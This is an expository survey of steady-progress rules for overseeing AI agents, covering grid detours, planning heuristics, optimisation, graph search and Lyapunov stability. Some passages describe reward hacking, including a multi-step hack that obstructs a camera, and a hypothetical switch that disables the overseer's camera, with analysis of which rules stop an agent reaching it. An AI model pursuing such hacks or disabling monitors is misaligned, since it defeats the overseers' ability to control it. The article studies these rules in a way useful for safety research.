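# Safety rules that require steady progress and the detours they forbid

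## What a steady-progress rule is, and a detour it forbids

A steady-progress rule allows an automated agent to take a step in a task only if the step does not make a certain number worse. An overseer watches this number, which represents how far the agent still has to go. AI safety researchers are interested in such rules because an agent that must show progress throughout has less room to pursue a long plan that nobody else understands. But the rules also forbid some good plans that begin by moving away from the goal.

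Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving feedback. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this process as a loop. The agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, starts in a state (a description of the current situation) and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and enters a new state. A policy assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over the task, often with later rewards given less weight. Training aims for a high return, which can mean giving up reward now for more later. One of Bista's examples is a robot that has to move away from its target to get around an obstacle.

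The overseer is the person or model that scores the agent. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a finished program passes its tests. A step score rates an intermediate step. Outcome rewards are easy to produce when a machine can check the answer, but a single final number doesn't show which step earned it. Step scores give denser feedback, though Bista warns that they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

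Exploiting a score is called reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. University of Toronto lecture slides quote an old case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. The agent earned reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the half that led away. A steady-progress rule would have forbidden the second half, which rewarding progress alone did not do.

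### The rule and its price

The monitored measure is the number that the overseer watches, and lower values mean closer to the goal. The strict steady-progress rule requires that the measure never rise from one step to the next. A detour is a stretch of a plan during which the measure gets worse before the plan succeeds. A local minimum is a state short of the goal from which every route to a better value first passes through a worse one. An agent that obeys the strict rule cannot get any closer to the goal once it reaches such a state.

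The price of the rule is the detour loss. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, Π for the set of all policies open to the agent, and Π with the subscript "rule" for those that obey the rule. Then

$$\text{detour loss} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \; - \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{rule}}} J(\pi).$$

The loss cannot be negative, because every policy that obeys the rule also belongs to the larger set. It is zero whenever at least one of the best policies in the larger set obeys the rule. The formula compares only the best policies in each set, so it does not measure how hard it may be for the agent to find a good policy in either.

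Restricting the set of policies in this way is standard practice in research on safe reinforcement learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines safe policies as those whose expected costs stay below given thresholds. These thresholds can apply to a single time step (stepwise safety) or to the total over all steps (cumulative safety). A steady-progress rule resembles stepwise safety because the strict rule does not let an agent make up for a bad step later, as a cumulative limit would. When actions have random results, a rule can require progress on every run or only on average, and these requirements can allow different policies. Nothing is random on the grid below, so the difference does not arise there.

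### A wall on a grid

An agent starts at (0,0) on a square grid and can move one cell up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal at (4,0) gives a reward of 1, each move subtracts 0.05, and rewards are not discounted over time. The agent may also stop at any time without penalty. A wall fills the cells (2,-1), (2,0) and (2,1). The monitored measure is grid distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the agent and the goal, ignoring walls. It starts at 4.

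Without the rule, the agent should walk round the end of the wall. The shortest way takes 8 moves, costs 0.40 and returns 0.6.

Under the strict rule, no route reaches the goal. To pass the wall, the agent must cross column 2 at least two rows above or below the centre line, and every cell where it can cross has a measure of 4 or more. The agent starts at 4 and each move changes the measure by exactly 1, so it cannot reach a crossing point without increasing the measure at some step. The only legal first move is to (1,0), where the measure is 3. That cell is a local minimum, because the wall blocks the way forward and every other move takes the measure back up to 4. Moving there loses 0.05, while standing still returns 0, which is the most that any policy that follows the rule can earn. The detour loss is therefore the full 0.6.

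Real robots get stuck this way even without such a rule. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024) describes a robot that steers by adding a pull towards the goal to a push away from nearby obstacles. The robot stops where the two cancel out, and the paper shows two runs that got stuck in the same place in front of a wall with the goal behind it. *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) reports the same behavior in a learning agent on a grid of four rooms. The agent usually heads straight for the goal and hits the obstacle, and a wider obstacle makes the far side harder to reach.

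Psychologists have studied animals in this layout since the start of the twentieth century, and they also call it a "detour". Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, trace this research to experiments such as Hobhouse's, in which a dog could see its owner through a window but had to go round by the door. Wolfgang Köhler later put something a dog badly wanted directly behind a small wire fence. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that the dog kept pushing at the fence, and that Köhler blamed "the very nearness" of the target. The dog's difficulty was self-control, whereas an agent under a steady-progress rule may know the way round and still not be allowed to take it.

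### Two looser rules

A designer who wants to keep some of the rule and recover some of the 0.6 can loosen it in two directions.

A rise budget lets the measure exceed its lowest value so far by at most a set amount, and a budget of zero gives the strict rule. A window rule requires that, from any point on the route, the measure reach a lower value within a fixed number of steps. Some versions instead require a weighted average of the next few values to be lower than the current one.

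Take the route through (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) and (3,0) to the goal. The measure runs 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It never stands more than 1 above its best value so far, so a rise budget of 1 admits the route, and the detour loss falls from 0.6 to nothing. The measure first drops below its starting value on the fifth move, so a window rule needs five steps. (With an equally weighted average it needs six: the next five values average 4.2, and the next six about 3.8.)

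The two rules apply differently to the other 8-move routes. To go round the upper end of the wall, the agent must get from (0,0) to (1,2) by moving up twice and right once, in some order.

| Order of the first three moves | Monitored measure, from start to goal | Largest rise above best so far | Longest wait for a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, right, up | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 steps |
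| right, up, up | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 5 steps |
| up, up, right | 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 5 steps |

In the middle row, a rise budget of 1 is enough only for an agent that plans ahead and doesn't begin by stepping towards the goal. Any naive agent would take that step, which sets its best value at 3. It may then never go above 4, so it can no longer get round the wall.

A different weakness of the window rule is that an overseer only learns that an agent has broken a five-step window after the five steps are over, unless the agent submits its plan beforehand. An overseer can check a rise budget after each step. But the window rule forces a moving agent to keep reaching lower values, whereas a rise budget of 1 lets it alternate between 4 and 5 forever. Since the measure here takes only whole numbers and has to fall from 4 to 0, an agent that keeps moving under a five-step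 window must arrive within 20 steps.

How large either allowance must be depends on the wall. Suppose the wall reached three cells either side of the centre line instead of one. The shortest route would take 12 moves and return 0.4, and the agent would need a rise budget of 3 or a window of nine steps. The required allowance would be larger, but the loss from the strict rule would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 because the longer detour returns less. At seven cells either side, the trip would take 20 moves and return zero, so the strict rule would lose nothing. The length of the detours that a rule forbids is therefore a poor guide to the detour loss.

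Changing the measure, where possible, works better than loosening the rule. If the overseer watches true walking distance, counting the way round the wall, the measure starts at 8 and falls by 1 with every move of a shortest route, so the strict rule allows that route. Planning theorists would call walking distance a descending measure, meaning that every solvable state short of the goal has a next state with a better value. But somebody has to compute it, and *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* points out that in most real environments nobody can estimate the true distance in advance. The paper's remedy is to look for a "bridge point" that the agent can reach and from which it can reach the goal. On the wall grid, (2,2) would work. Grid distance to (2,2) falls steadily from 4 to 0, and so does grid distance from there to the goal, so an agent under the strict rule could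 complete both legs. But to choose (2,2), the overseer would already need to know most of what there is to know about the wall.

### Task steps, training updates and scores

So far the rule has applied to the steps of a single task. It can also apply to successive versions of a system during training, or to the scores an overseer gives. Applying a result about one of these to another requires further argument.

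When the rule applies across training updates, the monitored measure is the system's overall performance, and no update may make it worse. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) proves that, under its method for training several agents together, the expected return never falls from one update to the next and every safety constraint holds throughout. The trained agents can still take detours within a task. An update that produces a policy of walking round the wall is acceptable because it raises the return.

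Forbidding setbacks between updates can also slow training, and for some simple problems mathematicians have worked out by how much. Gradient descent, the basic method for training a model, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error, or loss. If the adjustments are small enough, the loss falls every time. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, studied a basic classification problem with a fixed step size. They give a dataset of two examples on which a loss that never rises shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps. With a much larger step size, the loss swings up and down at first and then settles, reaching about 1/T² after a budget of T steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. This comparison holds for fixed step sizes. Wu and colleagues also mention methods that lengthen the step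 as the loss falls. These achieve faster rates while the loss still goes down every time, so on this problem a better algorithm can recover much of the speed that the rule seems to sacrifice.

For smooth bowl-shaped (convex) functions, *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps* (2023) showed that occasional long steps speed up convergence overall, even though they may temporarily increase the objective. Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, have since settled how much a schedule of step sizes fixed in advance can help. If every step is short enough to guarantee that the objective does not rise, the worst-case error after n steps is at least 1/(4n+1). A schedule that mixes short and long steps reduces the error at a rate of about 1/n^1.27, and they prove that no such schedule has a better exponent. After a thousand steps, ignoring constants, the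 mixed schedule's worst-case error is six or seven times smaller. These functions have no local minima, so the rule slows the learner but never leaves it stuck the way the wall leaves the agent stuck.

The measure can also be a test score for successive versions of a program that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing and kept an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, from which new versions could branch. Over 80 rounds, the score on a benchmark of software-repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the versions leading to the best one, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule against any drop in score would have ended that line at round 4. Another line might have done as well, so the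 rule might still have allowed most or even all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because their version without an archive always built on the latest working program, whatever its score. The scores also came from small samples of tasks and were noisy, so part of each dip may be luck.

When the rule applies to an overseer's scores, the measure is somebody's judgement. The agent may take a step only if the overseer rates it as no setback, and the result depends on how far the overseer can see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, Move 37 of their second game, that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. A rule tied to those players' opinion would have vetoed it. (Training on approval, in which an overseer predicts before seeing the outcome how useful a step will be, is a relative of this rule with its own terms.)

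### Why a designer might want it anyway

Harmful plans often need preparation. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-action reward hacks from multi-step ones, in which at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the return. In one of their test worlds, an agent on a grid earns reward for pushing a block to a target while a camera keeps count. The hack is to obstruct the camera first and then score twice. Obstructing the camera earns nothing by itself, so an overseer who requires every step to make progress may be able to stop the plan there, without having to work out the purpose of that step.

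A steady record is also easy to check. Computer scientists have long relied on this. In June 1949 Alan Turing wrote a three-page paper on how to verify a program, which Wiedijk's *A large routine* credits with the main concepts behind the best methods known today. To show that the program would eventually stop, Turing used what is now called a variant, a quantity that goes down on every pass and cannot go down for ever. Anyone who accepts that it goes down can accept that the program ends, without following the whole computation. Similarly, an overseer who watches a falling measure needs to compare only two numbers at a time.

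The overseer can learn only a limited amount from those numbers, though, because the rule judges plans by how the measure changes and ignores harm. Suppose the wall grid has a switch that turns off the overseer's camera. If the switch is at (0,2), the agent has to move two cells away from its starting row to reach it. That raises the measure to 6, so both the strict rule and a rise budget of 1 keep the agent from the switch. A five-step window lets the agent reach it, since (0,2) lies on one of the shortest routes. The strict rule also lets the agent reach it once the overseer measures true walking distance, the same change that stopped the rule from hindering the agent. If the switch is at (1,0), one step straight towards the goal, all of these rules let the agent reach it.

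## Planning and search theory: when a steady route to the goal exists

On the wall grid, the agent lost everything or nothing under the strict rule, depending on the measure. Researchers in automated planning have studied the same contrast across whole families of tasks. A planning task has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with known effects. These researchers call the monitored measure a heuristic, and they want it to spare a computer from searching, not to keep an agent safe. The mathematical question is still whether the agent can reach the goal without the measure ever getting worse.

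### Undoing a finished subgoal

The best-known small example is the Sussman anomaly. Block C stands on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The obvious measure of progress is the number of these pairings still missing, which starts at 2.

The only opening move that lowers this count is putting B on C, which brings it down to 1 but leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three. The agent's only legal move is then to take B off again, which undoes the finished pairing and returns the count to 2. It can then move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. Over the five moves, the count goes 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0.

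The agent could have reached the goal in three moves by first moving C to the table, and the count would have run 2, 2, 1, 0 without getting worse. A rule that demands an improvement at every step forbids that first move, because it leaves the count at 2, and so forces the agent into the trap. A rule that only forbids setbacks allows both the short route and the trap.

Rewording the rule doesn't always help. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, in *Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains*, give the example of rearranging a tower of four blocks from A, B, D, C to A, B, C, D, listed from the top. A already stands on B, as the goal requires, but taking A off is the only legal first move, so every plan must begin by breaking a correct pairing. Two of the goal's three pairings are missing at the start, and all three are missing after the first move. The number missing doesn't fall below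 2 until the fifth of six moves. The strict rule forbids the first move and so loses the whole value of the task. A rise budget of 1 or a window of five steps would recover it.

### Local minima in thirty planning domains

Practical planners use better measures of distance to the goal than a count of missing subgoals. Many of these measures simplify the problem by assuming that once a fact is true, it stays true. A truck that drives from one town to another then counts as being in both. The smallest number of actions that would reach the goal under this assumption is called h⁺, and it never exceeds the true distance. Computing h⁺ exactly is NP-hard, so planners approximate it.

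Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed h⁺ in 30 standard test domains, which are families of tasks with the same rules, such as delivering parcels by truck and plane. An exit is a state with a neighbour of lower value. On a bench, which is a flat stretch, the agent can reach an exit without the measure changing, but in a local minimum it cannot. The exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest exit at the same level, including any steps that raise the measure on the way. In the four-block task, the exit distance under the pairing count is 4 and the improvement comes on the fifth move, so a window rule must allow one step more than the exit distance.

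| Behaviour of h⁺ | Domains | Longest way from a local minimum to an exit |
|---|---|---|
| No local minima | 13: Blocksworld without an arm, Briefcaseworld, Ferry, Fridge, Grid, Gripper, Hanoi, Logistics, two simple versions of the Miconic elevator, Movie, Simple-Tsp, Tireworld | None needed |
| Local minima with a fixed limit | 4: Zenotravel, Satellite, Schedule, Dining Philosophers | At most 2, 4, 5 and 31 steps |
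| Local minima without a limit | 7: Blocksworld with an arm, Depots, Driverlog, Optical Telegraph, Pipesworld, PSR, Rovers | Grows with the task |
| Dead ends that h⁺ misses | 6: Airport, Assembly, Freecell, the full Miconic elevator, Mprime, Mystery | There may be no way out |

In the 13 domains without local minima, an agent under the strict rule can always reach the goal. For seven of them, including Logistics and Gripper, Hoffmann's proof also shows that a shortest plan never raises h⁺, so the strict rule adds no extra moves. In these domains, the first action of a shortest real plan also appears in some shortest simplified plan. Once the agent has carried it out, either the rest of the simplified plan still works, and h⁺ falls by one, or the action has undone something that the rest of the plan needs. In the second case, adding the reverse action repairs the plan, and h⁺ does not rise.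 For Grid, the proof shows only that there is some route along which h⁺ never rises, and that route may be longer than the shortest.

The Tower of Hanoi is an unusual member of this group. Its h⁺ equals the number of discs not yet in their final position. This number never has to rise, but in a tower of ten discs it stays the same until the largest disc moves to its place, which cannot happen before the 512th move. The strict rule allows the solution, but a window rule of any reasonable length forbids it.

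A delivery task shows how local minima arise. A truck has loaded two parcels for two different towns. A one-way street leads from the depot to each town, and a two-way road of ten segments joins the towns. At the depot h⁺ is 4, for two drives and two unloadings, because in the simplified world the truck can leave the depot twice without coming back. After the truck drives to one town, it must take the long road to the other, and h⁺ jumps to 12. The drive still reduces the true distance from 13 to 12. h⁺ rises only because its starting value was far too low. Lengthening the road can make this jump arbitrarily large, so no fixed rise budget covers the whole domain.

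Whether a task has local minima also depends on how it is written down. Blocksworld has none if a single action moves a block from place to place, but they can be arbitrarily deep if a robot arm picks the block up in one action and puts it down in another. Hoffmann's example is a tall stack that has to be rebuilt in the same order on top of a new block. The arm must take the entire stack apart before h⁺ falls below its starting value, and h⁺ rises in the meantime. An overseer who logs finer steps could therefore create detours that a coarser log would not contain.

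The danger is different in the last row of the table. Driving in Mystery uses up fuel stored in the town that the truck leaves. Because h⁺ ignores such losses, it can give a finite distance even when too little fuel is left to finish. The strict rule doesn't keep the agent out of these states, because it only compares one value with the next.

Hoffmann's planner FF handles local minima with something close to a window rule without a fixed length. It searches outward from the current state until it finds a lower value, goes there, and starts again. In 12 domains, both benches and local minima have a fixed limit, so with exact h⁺ the search time grows only polynomially with task size. FF, which uses an approximation of h⁺, excelled in all of them except Dining Philosophers, where the limit is 31.

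### Measures that lead straight to the goal

Seipp and colleagues turned the question round. They required a measure without any traps and asked how complicated it would have to be.

A state is solvable if the agent can reach the goal from it, and alive if it is also reachable from the start and is not a goal state. A measure is descending if every alive state has a next state with a lower value, as with walking distance on the wall grid. A measure avoids dead ends if every next state with a lower value than the alive state before it is solvable. Hill climbing, the simplest method that could use such a measure, moves to any next state with a lower value and stops when there is none.

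On a solvable task with a measure that has both properties, hill climbing always reaches the goal. The starting state is reachable and solvable. Suppose the current state is too, and isn't a goal. Then it is alive, so by the descending property at least one next state is lower, and by the second property any lower next state the agent picks is solvable. The agent therefore never gets stuck or enters a dead end. If the values are whole numbers, each move lowers the measure by at least 1, so the number of moves is at most the starting value minus the lowest value of any state. Since the agent must eventually stop and can only stop at a goal, it reaches one.

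A measure of this kind exists for every solvable task. Helmert, Sievers and colleagues point to one in *On the Complexity of Heuristic Synthesis for Satisficing Classical Planning*, the exact distance to the goal, which is infinite for unsolvable states. The first action of a shortest plan lowers this distance by one, and a step into a dead end never lowers it. So in principle, the detour loss comes entirely from the choice of measure. But a list of exact distances needs an entry for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the task.

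Helmert and colleagues prove that, for measures compact enough to write down, checking whether a given measure has the two properties is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a suitable compact measure exists. Deciding whether a planning task has any solution is just as hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known method for solving them avoids exponential time in the worst case.

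Part of this difficulty comes from unsolvable tasks, where no state is alive and so every measure qualifies. But when Helmert and colleagues also required the task to be solvable, the problem remained PSPACE-complete. Their proof uses tasks in which the agent never has a choice. Each task imitates a computer program step by step while a counter runs down from a very large number, and the goal is for the program to halt. If the counter is the measure, it falls at every step whether or not the program ever halts. Like Turing's variant from the previous section, the falling number guarantees that the process ends, but not that it ends at the goal, and finding out whether it does can be as hard as solving the task.

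The problem becomes easier if the measure itself marks the states to avoid. Helmert and colleagues let the measure give those states an infinite value and require every other non-goal state to have an improving next state. This avoids having to work out separately which states are solvable. Checking such a measure is coNP-complete, so a wrong one can be refuted with a single state where it fails, which is quick to verify once found. Finding a suitable measure is harder, one level up in the hierarchy of complexity classes.

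### Pairs of facts are often enough

These results concern the hardest tasks that anyone can construct. Seipp and colleagues found that very simple measures are enough in four standard domains (Blocksworld, Gripper, Spanner and VisitAll). Their measures add up points for facts about the current state, and they asked how many facts a single term in the sum must combine.

A score that gives points only for single facts cannot fall at every step of the four-block task, because the agent has to take A off B and later put it back. Under such a score, a given move always changes the total by the same amount, wherever the other blocks are. The two moves reverse each other, so they cannot both lower the total.

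Pairs of facts are enough in all four domains. In Blocksworld, a block scores 2 points if it stands on the wrong block, 1 if it stands on the table but belongs on a block, and −1 if it stands on the table and belongs there. The measure also adds a penalty for each pair of blocks in which one is in its final position but the other, which belongs somewhere below it, is not. The penalty is 2 points if the higher block in the pair is the top block of the goal tower, and it doubles for each position further down. The right-hand column shows the resulting values for the four-block task.

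| Move | Missing pairings | Measure with pairs of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 11 |
| A to the table | 3 | 6 |
| B to the table | 3 | 5 |
| D to the table | 3 | 2 |
| C onto D | 2 | 1 |
| B onto C | 1 | 0 |
| A onto B | 0 | −1 |

The opening move, which looked like a setback, is now the biggest improvement, because A was in the right place on top of three misplaced blocks. The scheme also fixes the Sussman anomaly, where the measure starts at 4. The tempting move of B onto C raises it to 7, and moving C to the table lowers it to 1, so the strict rule would forbid the first move and allow the short route.

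In Spanner, an agent walks one way down a corridor, collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. It can't go back for a spanner it left behind, so it can reach a dead end. Under the measure that Seipp and colleagues constructed, walking on counts as progress only if the agent carries every spanner from the places behind it. A steady-progress rule based on such a measure protects the agent from an irreversible mistake without blocking its route to the goal.

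Pairs are not always enough. Dold and Helmert (2024), in *Higher-Dimensional Potential Heuristics*, proved that however large a number you pick, some tasks need items combining that many facts. Most of their examples are artificial, such as a counter that changes one binary digit at a time, but one is a small building task from a standard domain. A robot stands on a row of four cells whose towers have heights 0, 1, 1 and 3, and it has to take one block off the last tower. It can only climb one level at a time, so it fetches a block from the depot, puts it on the third cell as a step, climbs up and removes the block from the last tower. Then it disposes of that block and comes back to remove the step. The number of cells at the wrong height rises from 1 to 2 when the robot places the step, and reaches zero only with the eleventh and last action. The only other plans that work add pointless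 loops to this one, and a measure that falls with every action must combine at least three facts. Scaffolding like this is common in ordinary work. Still, Dold and Helmert found few standard domains that need more than pairs, and they took this as a sign that simple measures are often enough.

All of this concerns whether a simple measure exists. Seipp and colleagues found their measures by thinking about each domain, and their results do not provide a method for finding one in a new domain.

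### A language model writes the measure

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for that job. They asked for a slightly weaker property than the two above. A "direct" measure must behave well only at states the agent can reach from the start through a series of improvements, since hill climbing never visits any others.

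The model receives the rules of a domain and writes a measure as a Python program. A checker then follows the improving moves on a set of small training tasks. At the first state where no move improves the measure, it stops and returns that state to the model, with its value and the values of all the next states. The model writes a new version, and this repeats until a version passes every training task or the model runs out of attempts. A task also counts as passed if the checker finds no fault within 30 seconds.

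Pereira and colleagues tested the results on ten domains with 90 tasks each, most of them much larger than the training tasks. Hill climbing solved an average of 623.3 of the 900 tasks, about 69%. An earlier method by the same researchers has the model write 25 candidates and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks.

| How the measure came about | Tasks solved with a full search | Tasks solved by hill climbing |
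|---|---|---|
| FF's approximation of h⁺ | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 candidates | 573 | 430 |
| Repaired using only scores on training tasks | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Repaired using counterexamples | not reported | 623.3 |

The bottom two rows come from the same loop with different feedback, so the counterexamples account for most of the gain under hill climbing. With counterexamples, the model also needed only about 3.4 candidates per run instead of 25, and checking took around 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 hours of computer time for the earlier method. In Blocksworld, however, the earlier method's measures did better under hill climbing, solving all 90 tasks against an average of 77.3.

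Sokoban and Floortile were the hardest. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a warehouse and can easily get one permanently stuck in a corner. The two took about nine and eight candidates per run, respectively, and hill climbing solved only 30 and 40.7 of their 90 tasks. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing reached a state with no improving move only once, in Floortile. Every other failure was a run that hit the five-minute limit. For a steady-progress rule, how often the search gets stuck matters more than how many tasks it solves, since slow code is easier to fix than a trap. A run that timed out might have got stuck later, so these results don't prove that hill climbing rarely gets stuck.

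In one example of the model's repairs, block 1 stands on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The model's first measure gave this state a value of 4, and lifting either upper block raised it to 5, because the penalty for blocks that obstruct each other applied only once the arm held one of them. The final version applies this penalty from the start, so the starting value is 6 and lifting a block lowers it to 5. Using true walking distance removed the detour round the wall in the same way.

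Producing a direct measure for a puzzle domain now takes a handful of calls to a language model. But the method depends on complete formal rules, from which the checker can work out every possible next state. An overseer of an agent that negotiates a contract or runs a laboratory has no such rules.

### Objects in each other's way

Robots that tidy shelves often have to make room first. *Uniform Object Rearrangement* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot arm that moves identical round objects around a crowded surface, one at a time, and cannot lift them over one another. The paper calls a task monotone if some solution moves each object at most once, directly to its final place. In a non-monotone task, at least one object must first go to a temporary position, called a buffer. The simplest example is two objects that have to swap places, since each occupies the other's final place.

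Suppose the overseer counts the objects that are out of place. If two objects must swap places, moving one to a buffer leaves the count unchanged. A rule against setbacks allows this move, but a rule that requires progress at every step forbids it. If the overseer instead measures the total distance between the objects and their final places, the move may increase that distance, in which case both rules forbid it.

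How often a buffer is necessary depends on crowding. Wang and colleagues generated 50 random arrangements of ten objects at each of several densities (the share of the surface that the objects cover). Based on the results, they took their monotone test tasks from densities up to 0.2 and their non-monotone ones from 0.125 to 0.425. A rule that each object moves only once, to its final position, therefore rarely matters on a fairly empty table but rules out most tasks on a crowded one. The rule saves very little by comparison. If twenty objects all have to move and one needs a buffer, the job takes 21 moves instead of 20.

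### Giving up cleared ground

Mathematicians have measured the disadvantage of never going backwards most exactly in a pursuit game. A team of searchers has to catch an invisible and arbitrarily fast fugitive in a network of corridors, which mathematicians treat as a graph. A corridor is clear once the searchers can be sure that the fugitive isn't in it. If they leave the junction between a clear corridor and an uncleared one unguarded, the fugitive may slip back, and they have to clear the corridor again. A search that never lets this happen is called monotone. Monotonicity is a stricter requirement than a steady-progress rule on the number of uncleared corridors, because it forbids giving up one clear corridor even to clear two others.

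In the standard graph-searching game, requiring steady progress does not increase the number of searchers needed. LaPaugh proved that if a given number of searchers can clear a graph, the same number can do it without letting any cleared part become contaminated again.

This changes in connected search, where the cleared part must also stay in one piece. Some graphs then need more searchers if the team may never lose any part it has cleared. *From Pathwidth to Connected Pathwidth* (Dereniowski, 2010) shows that if k searchers can clear a graph in the standard game, 2k + 3 can clear it in a way that is both connected and monotone. Since a connected search never needs fewer searchers than the standard game, requiring monotone progress at most roughly doubles the team.

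*Searching by Heterogeneous Agents* (Dereniowski, Kuszner and Ostrowski, 2021) gives every corridor a colour and allows each searcher to use corridors of only one colour. Letting these searchers give up cleared ground can reduce the number needed, even on trees, which are graphs without loops. The paper also cites an earlier result about searchers who have to discover the graph as they go. If they may never give up cleared ground, the team can be larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of junctions, even on trees, so the ceiling of about two holds only for searchers who have a map.

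Requiring a monotone search can also worsen measures other than the size of the team. Dereniowski (2014), in *Maximum vertex occupation time and inert fugitive*, minimised the longest time any one junction stays occupied, in a version of the problem where the fugitive moves only when a searcher is about to arrive. For every whole number k, Dereniowski constructed a graph on which a monotone search must occupy some junction for more than 19k steps, while a search that may give up ground needs at most 18k + 1. The better search gives up the passage between the two halves of the graph piece by piece while it clears the second half, then clears the passage again at the end. The gap grows without limit as k grows, but proportionally the proven difference is only about 6%.

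### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

A worst-case ceiling applies to every task. In a solvable Satellite task, an exit under h⁺ is at most four steps from any local minimum, so a designer would know that a five-step window is long enough. Results showing only that bad cases exist carry less weight. Driverlog tasks can be constructed with local minima of any depth, but such tasks may rarely come up in practice. FF did well on the competition tasks in Airport, Assembly and Rovers, three domains from the lower half of the table, because those tasks included few of the worst cases.

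Good benchmark results can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011) suspected that planners guided by measures like h⁺ owed much of their success to similarities among the traditional test domains. Five of the seven domains in the first international planning competition were variations on transport, as were three of the six in the third. For the fourth, in 2004, Hoffmann and colleagues started from possible applications such as airport traffic and power network repair. Hoffmann's study of h⁺ includes five domains from that competition, and all five have local minima. In Dining Philosophers the way out of a local minimum has a fixed maximum length, Airport has dead ends that h⁺ misses, and in the other three the way out can be arbitrarily long. All 13 domains without local minima come from older collections. Five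 domains are a small sample, and the organisers had looked for kinds of structure that the older benchmarks lacked, so the share of ordinary tasks with a steady route under h⁺ could lie almost anywhere between the shares in the older and newer collections.

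## Control theory: stability proofs that allow temporary setbacks

Control theory studies how to steer systems such as cars, pendulums and aircraft. Unlike planning tasks, which have separate states and exact rules, these systems have states made up of continuously varying numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds. A basic question in the field is whether a system will settle at the state its designer chose. Since Aleksandr Lyapunov's work in the 1890s, engineers have usually answered it by looking for a measure that falls at every step.

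Control engineers use this condition in two ways. They can check a finished controller against it to prove stability, and a failed proof doesn't change how the controller behaves. They can also build the condition into the controller, which changes where the system goes, and a badly chosen measure of progress can then stop the system short of its target.

### A measure that falls at every step

Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the successive states of a system under a fixed controller, with the target at 0. A Lyapunov function V is a continuous measure with

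$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ for } x\neq 0, \qquad V(x_{k+1})<V(x_k) \ \text{ whenever } x_k\neq 0.$$

The values of V keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit. The proof must also show that this limit is zero, since numbers can fall forever without getting near zero (1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on never get below 1). Suppose V levelled off at a positive value. The state would then stay forever in a region that excludes the target. If the system's motion is continuous and V grows without limit far from the target, V must drop by at least some fixed amount at every step in that region. V would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V goes to zero, and the state goes to the target.

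A system that starts close to the target also stays close, because V cannot rise to the values it has further out. Engineers call a system with both properties asymptotically stable, or "stable" for short.

### Letting the measure rise for a few steps

The proof needs less than a fall at every step. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) gives an example that fails a test of progress at each step but passes when the test looks only at every second step. Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard (2022), in *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, replaced the fall at every step with a fall on average. They choose a number of steps M and weights σ₁ to σ_M, none of them negative, and require

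$$\frac{\sigma_1 V(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_M V(x_M)}{M} < V(x_0), \qquad \frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_M}{M}\geq 1.$$

With M = 1 and a weight of 1, this is the ordinary condition.

Stability still follows. Because the weighted average of the next M values is lower than V(x₀), at least one of those values must be lower too. The same argument applies from that state, so a still lower value follows within another M steps. Repeating this gives a falling series of low points, which go to zero by the earlier argument. Between low points the state may move away from the target. But if a single step can multiply its distance from the target by at most some factor L, then M − 1 steps can multiply it by at most L^(M−1), so the excursions shrink along with the low points.

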